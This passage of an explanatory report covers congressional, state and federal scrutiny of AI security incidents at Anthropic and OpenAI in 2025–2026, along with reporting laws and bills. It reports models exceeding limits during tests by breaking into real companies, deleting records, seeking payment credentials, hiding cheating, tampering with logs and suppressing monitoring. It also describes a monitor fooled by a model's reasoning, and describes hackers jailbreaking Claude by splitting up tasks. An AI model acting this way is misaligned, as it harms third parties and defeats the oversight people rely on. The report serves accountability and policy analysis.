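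OpenAI does not appear to have published replies to Casar's second letter, to Blumenthal or to Hawley, so it is unclear whether the company met their deadlines of September 15, September 24 and October 1. It may have sent answers or documents privately, and Hawley would have had reasons to keep internal records confidential during an investigation. Congress does not appear to have issued a subpoena over the attack either. Hawley would normally have needed Kim's agreement to issue one, but that might not have been hard to get, given what Kim said at the hearing.

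## Congressional questions to Anthropic about security, 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and September 2026, members of Congress questioned Anthropic about three different kinds of failure. Hackers had used its model Claude to spy on other organizations, the company had accidentally published some of its source code, and Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. The word "cybersecurity" covers all three, and legislators often raise several kinds of cybersecurity problem in one letter.

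Security at an AI company covers at least three tasks. The company has to protect its code and model weights from theft and leaks, stop customers from using its models to attack other people, and contain models under test so that they don't reach outside systems. Even strong protection for model weights does not stop a spy from opening an account and paying for access.

### The espionage campaign and the December hearing

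Anthropic reported on November 13, 2025, that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign that September. The hackers tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. They built their system around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

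On November 26 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. All three signatories were Republican chairmen, including Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the full committee, so they had far more power than most people who write to AI companies. They were also friendlier than most, crediting Anthropic with a central role in detecting the campaign, asking no numbered questions, and accepting that such attacks could happen "even when providers maintain strong safeguards."

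Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to testify under oath on December 17. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the official transcript. Graham said the hackers had hidden their location, split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude they were doing ethical security testing.

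Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, asked why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to notice, but neither he nor Graham offered a standard for judging whether that was slow. When Graham described the hackers' tricks, Magaziner said that a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should raise "an instant flag." But honest security staff routinely make that request, and a flag could block them too, as happened to Hugging Face's defenders in July 2026.

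Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, wondered whether the attackers might be "sleeping inside the program now." Graham reminded him that they had not infiltrated Anthropic. The difference matters because a company responds to an intruder by fixing the security flaw and searching its own network, but responds to a customer who misuses its product by monitoring how people use it.

The hearing revealed little about Anthropic's own conduct. Members spent much of it on chip sales to China, immigration, electricity for data centers and quantum computing. Graham asked for more government testing of models, faster sharing of threat information, and AI tools for defenders. His written testimony also supported limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as Chinese spies. He could not say how the Department of Homeland Security views incidents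 like this one. When Magaziner asked what regulation was needed, only Google's witness answered, and he described a voluntary framework. Axios reported that Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, raised the possibility of a working group with industry. Anthropic gave House members closed briefings in the spring of 2026, and CyberScoop reported that Ogles was planning a hearing about Mythos, Anthropic's newest family of models.

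Members largely accepted Anthropic's account of the attack, though outsiders had been more skeptical. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that the company had published no technical data that others could use to investigate, and asked why Chinese spies would choose an American model when they had Chinese ones. Graham's testimony partly answered both points. He thought the hackers had probably picked Claude for its coding ability, and he said Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. He based the attribution to China on the hackers' network, their choice of targets and their working hours, which included Chinese lunch breaks and holidays. That is a reasonable case, but the public still had to rely on Anthropic for the underlying evidence.

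### The leaked source code

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Amodei on April 2, 2026, after Anthropic accidentally released more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, the second such leak in just over a year. He gave the letter exclusively to Axios, and its contents are known mainly from Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026).

Gottheimer argued on national security grounds, writing that Claude had become critical to American operations and that "if it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge." The leak was less serious than he suggested. The code belonged to the program through which people use Claude, so a rival could copy that program but would need the model's weights to rebuild the model itself. Anthropic said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data and was "caused by human error, not a security breach."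 Nobody broke in, but a company that publishes its own secrets by mistake twice has a security problem.

In the letter, Gottheimer also asked why Anthropic had weakened its safety policy by removing a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. He worried that hackers would misuse Mythos, and he wanted the company to stop Chinese firms from distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Firms that do this use Claude as customers, so better protection for source code would not stop them. Axios summarized one passage as being about a Chinese group "hacking Claude," although Graham had testified that the group misused Claude without breaking into Anthropic. The confusion could be Gottheimer's or the reporter's.

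Neither side appears to have published an answer to that letter. A second, narrower letter from Gottheimer worked much better. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had let about forty companies use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. According to Gottheimer, participants had to sign an agreement that barred them from telling other organizations about the weaknesses they found. He asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement so that a large hospital could warn a small one that used similar software. He sent copies of the letter to the Treasury Secretary, the heads of several security and intelligence agencies, and the chief executives of four competitors.

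Anthropic then announced exceptions for urgent threats, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2026), dated May 18. The press release is not neutral evidence that his letter caused the change, and Anthropic's partners may have been complaining too. Still, few other letters to AI companies have led so quickly to what the sender wanted. Gottheimer had asked for one thing, which Anthropic could do immediately, with little effort and without admitting fault.

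### Claude's break-ins during tests

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents by July 24, and told the affected organizations on July 27. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30 and disclosed a fourth incident on September 9.

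All four happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | What it did when its targets looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized the company as real and carried on |
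| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security firm's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
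| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Claude used a connection that people had left open, so Reuters's report that both companies' agents had broken out (Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*) is accurate only for OpenAI. This makes the Claude incidents weaker evidence of its skill at escaping and stronger evidence of human carelessness. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

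### Seventeen questions from 22 Democrats

Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, who led the August 10 letter to OpenAI, sent a letter to Anthropic the same day with 20 colleagues. It deals almost entirely with containment, which makes it more precise than Gottheimer's April letter. The members asked when each incident began, whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's systems, and how often its internally used models had exceeded their permissions in the past year. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the 17 questions, most of which have several parts.

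In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It mostly blamed the test setup, because the models had written in their reasoning that they thought the internet was simulated. In Question 16, the members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that models often leave out of their written reasoning what actually drives their behavior. They asked whether the company had examined the models' internal activity, or rerun the tests with altered evidence, to see whether the models actually believed what they had written.

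Anthropic replied on the August 24 deadline. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of September 15. He wrote that it did not fully answer most of the questions. The reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results.

A week later, Anthropic published the results and changed its view. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points with edited inputs. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although it made the model more likely to mention possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 shown the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to identify the system as real.

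Anthropic concluded that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. It conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" in July about what Claude believed. The research model had originally behaved well, but it continued its attack in most reruns. Casar's group had asked the right question a month earlier, though Anthropic may have planned the experiments anyway, since it was already discussing an outside review with the testing group METR in July.

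The September assessment also filled several other gaps that Casar had listed. The table includes what Anthropic published on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| What Casar found missing | What Anthropic had published by September 9 |
|---|---|
| Whether the three incidents were the only ones | A fourth incident, and no others as severe in a search of 481 million records |
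| How a model tried to get money, and how close it came | Mythos 5 tried credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, without success |
| The logs | A transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, but not of the others |
| How often internally used models had left their permitted environment in a year | No total; a review of recent internal tests found no break-outs to outside systems, but models had made use of several misconfigurations |
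| Whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23 | A statement that neither company knew about the open connection |
| When staff must report incidents to leaders, victims and the government | A plan for regular public reports on model behavior, with criteria for what to include |
| A guarantee against a repeat, and a halt to work on self-improving AI until then | New safeguards and support for a coordinated slowdown, but no guarantee |

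Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate answer to Casar's second letter. As with OpenAI, the main information still missing was a yearly total and a clear explanation of when managers have to tell the government.

According to Casar, Anthropic's August 24 reply dated the earliest incident to April, but the fourth incident took place in January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. It did not say what day it found the incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it already knew when it answered Congress.

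### Which evidence bears on which kind of security

The break-ins during tests provide almost no evidence about whether a thief could steal Claude's weights, because they happened on separate computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. The source code leaks are more relevant, because the company's checks on what it publishes failed twice, but the weights are separate and presumably better guarded. Graham's sworn statement that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic concerned one campaign in 2025.

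The most useful information about the weights comes from Anthropic's own description of a security drive that began in early April 2026, around the time of Gottheimer's letter. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It said the drive was a response to the growing power of its models and its heavy use of AI agents. The measures are sensible, but no legislator could check them from outside. They also imply that the earlier defenses had fallen behind, and Anthropic admitted that its exposure had been growing faster than its protection.

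The espionage campaign is the main evidence on misuse. Determined customers got around Anthropic's safeguards for about two weeks before the safeguards detected them. Anthropic later tested the filters on one of its released models and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied. This is only mildly reassuring about misuse, because Claude did not try to disguise what it was doing in those tests, while the Chinese hackers had split up their work to make it look innocent.

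The four incidents show that Anthropic relied too heavily on one barrier, the test environment's configuration, which nobody verified. They don't show whether Claude could get out of a properly sealed sandbox. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident on August 4 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online, but that doesn't show this either, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

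If containment fails, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own behavior. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how well simulations predict real behavior. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

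Casar's group asked which internal systems a compromised model could use to influence the training or safety testing of its successors. Casar named this among the most notable questions that Anthropic had not addressed. A model with that kind of access is both a containment problem and a threat to the company's secrets, so these two kinds of security begin to overlap once a company uses its own models for internal work.

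### Candor and negligence

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure earned it goodwill. Ogles thanked the company for its report, and Magaziner said he was grateful for it but also pressed Graham about the delay. After the July 2026 disclosure, however, the House Democrats wrote of "potential negligence" and wanted Congress to investigate Anthropic's "culpability."

The letters do not show that lawmakers in general had lost confidence. Republican chairmen wrote the friendly letter and Democrats wrote the hostile one, and they were responding to different events. Anthropic had caught a foreign adversary in 2025, whereas in 2026 its own models did the damage and it investigated only after a competitor's admission. Seven fewer members signed the letter to Anthropic than the one to OpenAI, but that could just as easily reflect the smaller scale of the incidents as greater trust.

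Anthropic's candor should arguably count in its favor. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the attacks, so it could probably have kept quiet. It then disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better. If lawmakers treat every disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing, other companies will learn not to search their records for incidents.

Casar argued that the disclosures themselves revealed negligence. He wrote that attacks had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic would ever have found them on its own. The January incident strengthened this criticism because it had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Disclosing the incidents was more honest than hiding them, but it did not undo any harm they had caused.

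Both views can be right. Anthropic gave lawmakers reason to trust its honesty more, but also to doubt its care in running tests. For a month the public had only the July explanation, which was sincere as far as anyone can tell but too favorable to the company. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a better safeguard against such mistakes than another letter, because it gives the investigators wide access to test records and to employees, who may share confidential information with them.

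## Subpoenas, lawsuits and reporting laws

In August 2026, Greg Casar and his House colleagues asked OpenAI roughly how often its models had reached the open internet without permission, but OpenAI gave no total. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later obtained a closely related figure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta cited both figures in a lawsuit he filed on November 16.

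His count may not cover exactly the events Casar had in mind. But Bonta, unlike Casar, could order OpenAI to produce records and take it to court.

### What a state can demand

State attorneys general also began with a letter, making requests that OpenAI was free to refuse. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of them called on the company to protect employees who report harmful conduct and to stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show that the testing was safe.

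Alabama had also taken part in a coalition effort. On August 24, its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. OpenAI must name every employee involved in the attack or in the tests behind it and hand over all documents about both, including drafts and messages. It must also produce all documents about any other break-in by one of its models.

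The instructions matter as much as the requests because they require OpenAI to explain any gaps in its response, whereas a company can skip half of a senator's questions without explaining why. If OpenAI has no documents on a subject, it must say so. If someone destroyed a document, it must identify the person, the date and the reason. If it withholds something as legally privileged, it must list the author, the recipients and the subject. Whoever compiles the response must sign an affidavit.

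Alabama has asked OpenAI for the name of every employee who has raised any concern about the safety or security of model testing, along with the related documents. Like the messages Hawley requested, the documents might show whether anyone objected to continuing the tests. But the request for names could backfire, because to comply, OpenAI's lawyers would have to compile a list of the company's internal critics, some of whom may have expected anonymity. Marshall could have asked for the complaints first and the names later.

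A demand for "all documents" about tests that involved tens of thousands of agents also covers more material than anyone could read, and companies usually negotiate narrower requests. Neither side appears to have published what OpenAI handed over.

A larger group of 42 state attorneys general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June about its advertising, data practices and handling of minors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The company replied that it took their concerns seriously and would "engage constructively."

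### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, the day of Josh Hawley's Senate hearing (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The subpoena was meant to compel more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

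The state now alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply," according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the court papers. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both sides could be sincere, since a company can hand over many documents but not the ones investigators most want.

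Less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued the corporation that runs the business and the nonprofit that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights.

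Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also argues that the company had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records. Some of the facts are awkward for OpenAI, including its own report in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But keeping an incident private isn't necessarily deceptive, so the state will have to point to particular statements that were likely to mislead people.

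The nuisance claim is weaker. The agents attacked one company and, according to Hugging Face, reached five customer datasets, so Bonta has to rely mainly on the danger to everyone else. Local governments in California won a nuisance case against companies that had promoted lead paint they knew was hazardous, but by then the paint was in many homes, whereas most of the harm Bonta describes hasn't happened.

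Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's conduct lawful, though they might help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Pusateri also listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, such as publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. Those steps may matter more in court, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

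The fines could be small, depending on how a judge counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the judge counted every misled customer separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. His request for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models is more important, because a company that disobeys such an order can be held in contempt of court.

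No court appears to have ruled on these allegations yet. If OpenAI's first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Private plaintiffs, who filed a separate suit on September 29, can use discovery too. Much of that evidence may stay sealed, and companies often settle before a trial would make it public.

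### The Federal Trade Commission

On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with the demands told Axios that each was more than 50 pages long and that the agency had asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organizations and to compel top executives to testify.

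Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Sam Altman could decline Hawley's invitation to a hearing, but if an executive ignored an FTC demand, the agency would probably ask a court for an order.

The FTC is using its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which explains its interest in marketing. Advertising strong safeguards that a company didn't have could be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test fits the Hugging Face attack better, since the victim couldn't opt out of OpenAI's experiment. Neither test specifies in advance how a company should build a sandbox.

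OpenAI replied, "We will engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and it might close the investigation without doing so.

Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Anthropic has been fighting the administration over military uses of Claude, so it might reasonably question the inquiry's independence. But OpenAI received the same kind of demand, and the incidents would justify an investigation under any president.

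### Laws that require reports

Officials normally issue subpoenas after something has gone wrong and an outsider has noticed. A reporting law requires companies to disclose information before officials ask for it. California, New York and the European Union have each passed one that covers frontier AI companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
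|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros); most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers on a similar scale | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; the strictest duties generally start at 10^25 calculations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of release | Much the same | A summary of training content; the code also calls for summaries of safety documents where needed |
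| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
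| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a simpler way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

SB 53 makes some of AI developers' earlier promises legally binding. In 2025, Google could argue that it owed the public no safety report while Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental." Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new frontier model to the public, and say in it how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also follow its own safety framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, which no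 earlier promise clearly covered.

The weakness of SB 53 is that the company still writes the framework. Vague rules are easier to comply with than demanding ones, so the law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to weaken them. It also doesn't require an outside audit.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident." The table compares each with what OpenAI and its outside investigators have said about the attack.

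| Kind of incident | Facts of the attack | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, leading to death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Nothing near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
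| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents hid their cheating and interfered with logs | Probably |

The last row matters most. OpenAI could say that its agents hacked as instructed, but ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software and wasn't designed to test whether agents would mislead OpenAI.

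It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only optimizing for a better score and did limited damage. California could answer that SB 53 expressly lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe, and that about 700 agents had just carried one out. California's argument seems stronger, but a company deciding by itself whether to file a report could persuade itself otherwise.

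If the attack counts as a reportable incident, OpenAI had 15 days from "discovering" it to report it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, which makes the deadline August 4. An official could argue that the 15 days began on July 5, when responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in inside OpenAI. The report would then have been due on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

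New York's 72-hour deadline would have helped more. Counting from July 5, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack began, though the company would first have had to recognize the internal break-in as a reportable incident. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, so counting from July 20, OpenAI's first report would have been due on July 25. The company could object that it had never put the research model on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, did some of the damage.

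Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent California a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The state will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports starting in 2027.

The law covers Anthropic's incidents even less well. Claude broke into real companies' systems but did not try to disguise what it was doing, so those cases probably fall outside all four categories. California's legislators wrote the law mostly around deaths, huge losses and deception, so it can miss a damaging break-in that is done openly and physically hurts nobody. OpenAI's September proposal would cover such cases, since it calls for written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.

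It would also require someone to define an incident. OpenAI had disclosed 27 losses of control and acknowledged more than 80 to California. Two senators wrote in October that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" at OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure that includes evading monitoring and "other unexpected actions." All these numbers could be correct, but without a common definition, legislators can't use them to compare two companies, or one company's record from year to year.

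Washington took a first step in early October, when the Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate for companies to notify the government and fix the problem immediately when incidents occur, according to Axios. Axios mentioned no statute or penalty behind the mandate, and an administration can quickly drop a mandate of this kind.

### Bills in Congress

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced models to take part and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

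That penalty is much heavier than California's, but the ban applies to release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would have made a difference only if the government had asked about that model during development. If the Energy Department held copies of several companies' weights, a thief would also have one more place to steal them from.

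Bernie Sanders and Casar want to go further and pause the development of advanced AI. A pause would need inspectors more than any other proposal, since a company could keep training in secret. It is also the proposal most open to the objection that China would keep developing it.

A third approach is to make companies pay for the damage their agents do. Existing law is poorly suited to this. Federal hacking law generally punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this one. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, and most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove that. Hawley and Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act, also from September 2025, would let people sue over a defective AI system much as they can over a defective product. It may not help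 people harmed by a model that is still being tested, because the company hasn't sold it to anyone.

A major advantage of liability is that legislators don't need to know how to build a secure sandbox, because a company that expects to pay damages for escapes will work that out for itself. But the threat only works if victims sue. OpenAI announced the attack in a post titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, and a partner may have good business reasons not to sue. The threat is also limited because no AI company could pay the damages from a true catastrophe.

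None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and all lapse in January when the current Congress ends. The catastrophic-risk bill that Ted Cruz and John Thune were writing may have the best chance next year, because Thune controls what reaches the Senate floor.

### Who sets the rules

The debate over federal legislation is also about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress does not appear to have passed a law that preempts SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

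The companies' best argument for preemption is that they face duplicate demands. OpenAI has received demands from 42 attorneys general jointly, from Alabama and California separately, and from the FTC. Several of these cover overlapping records but require different formats. A single federal standard would cost less to follow. It could also be stricter than any state's, though supporters of preemption don't usually intend that.

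Twenty organizations took the opposite position in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to set minimum requirements and let states exceed them. They also wanted the government to write binding safety standards and require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow." The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

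The gap between 27 incidents and 80 is good evidence for their point about transparency, but it doesn't show that the government would write good standards. Officials know less than the companies about how to contain these models, and a detailed rule could be out of date within months. Mandatory audits avoid some of that problem, because an auditor can check whether a company's safeguards work without prescribing which ones to use.

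A preemptive federal law might end California's lawsuit, depending on its wording. Bonta is relying on general laws about business practices and nuisance, which also apply to paint makers and car dealers. His case could continue if Congress displaced only state laws written for AI, but a broader clause might stop it.

SB 53 already accommodates the companies' concerns about secrecy by letting developers redact published material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. But lawsuits, like hostile letters, can penalize companies for being candid. Bonta, for example, is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. U.S. aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could offer similar protection to companies that report quickly, while heavily penalizing those that stay silent. Neither SB 53 nor the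 FTC's general powers do this systematically.

### Letters to the White House

Legislators have also put questions to the executive branch, partly because it has shown that it can shut off a model overnight. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. People later described it as a narrow "jailbreak," a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

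Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The two sides then negotiated in private. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

This account comes from an August 3 letter published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office (2026). Gillibrand and four other Democrats, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, sent it to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials. They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. They asked what standard decides whether a model is too dangerous, which law allows the restriction, how a company can respond to the evidence or appeal, and whether officials had used the threat of export controls to get companies to change their models informally.

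The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but they objected to the process. They thought the absence of clear rules was already helping China, because customers who can lose an American model without notice will consider a Chinese one. Opponents of regulation usually make the reverse argument, that rules will help China. As evidence, the senators mentioned that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, which is suggestive at best, since AI stocks move for many reasons. Their stronger example was that Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help.

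Legislators have more leverage over a cabinet department than over OpenAI, and the senators reminded the administration that it should keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it uses export controls, a power that Congress delegated. But all five senators were in the minority, and in September the White House still had not published its framework for testing models, so their first question had no public answer by the deadline.

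On October 13, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent the White House a less critical letter. They called for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They asked for faster work on safety standards and enough capacity at the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test advanced models independently. Qualified private testers would add to that capacity.

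The two senators also urged the administration to give the federal center that evaluates AI models the budget and expertise to keep pace with the companies. The White House can request that money and reallocate some of it, but Congress has to appropriate it.

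## What evidence could justify confidence

In July 2024, Jason Kwon wrote to five senators that OpenAI was dedicated to rigorous safety protocols. That may well have been true, but the senators learned very little from the letter, because an executive at a careless company would have written much the same thing.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence, shows how little. It requires two estimates: how likely the evidence would be if the company were careful, and how likely it would be if the company were careless. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

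odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a senator thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 99 percent of careful companies and 90 percent of careless ones would send a reassuring letter, a careful company is 1.1 times as likely to send one. Receiving the letter raises the odds that the company is careful to 1.1 to 1, or a probability of about 52 percent. If 90 percent of careful companies and 30 percent of careless ones would pass an audit, the ratio is 3, and passing raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent. All the figures in the table are invented.

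| Evidence | Careful companies that would produce it | Careless companies that would produce it | Probability of being careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reassuring letter | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| A pass from a strict auditor | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A fail from a strict auditor | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| A pass from a lenient auditor | 95% | 80% | 54% |

Ten letters are hardly better evidence than one, because a company that sends the first will send the other nine. A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. How confident someone should be after an audit also depends on how confident they were before it. After a pass from the strict auditor, a skeptic who had put the probability at 20 percent should raise it to 43 percent, and an admirer who had put it at 80 percent should raise it to 92 percent.

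A fail from the strict auditor changes the senator's mind more than a pass does. If companies can keep failed audits private, the public loses the most informative results and can't tell how many audits a company went through before it published one.

"Careful" is also too broad in practice, so the senator would need a separate calculation for testing, for security and for each promise.

### Six questions about any evidence

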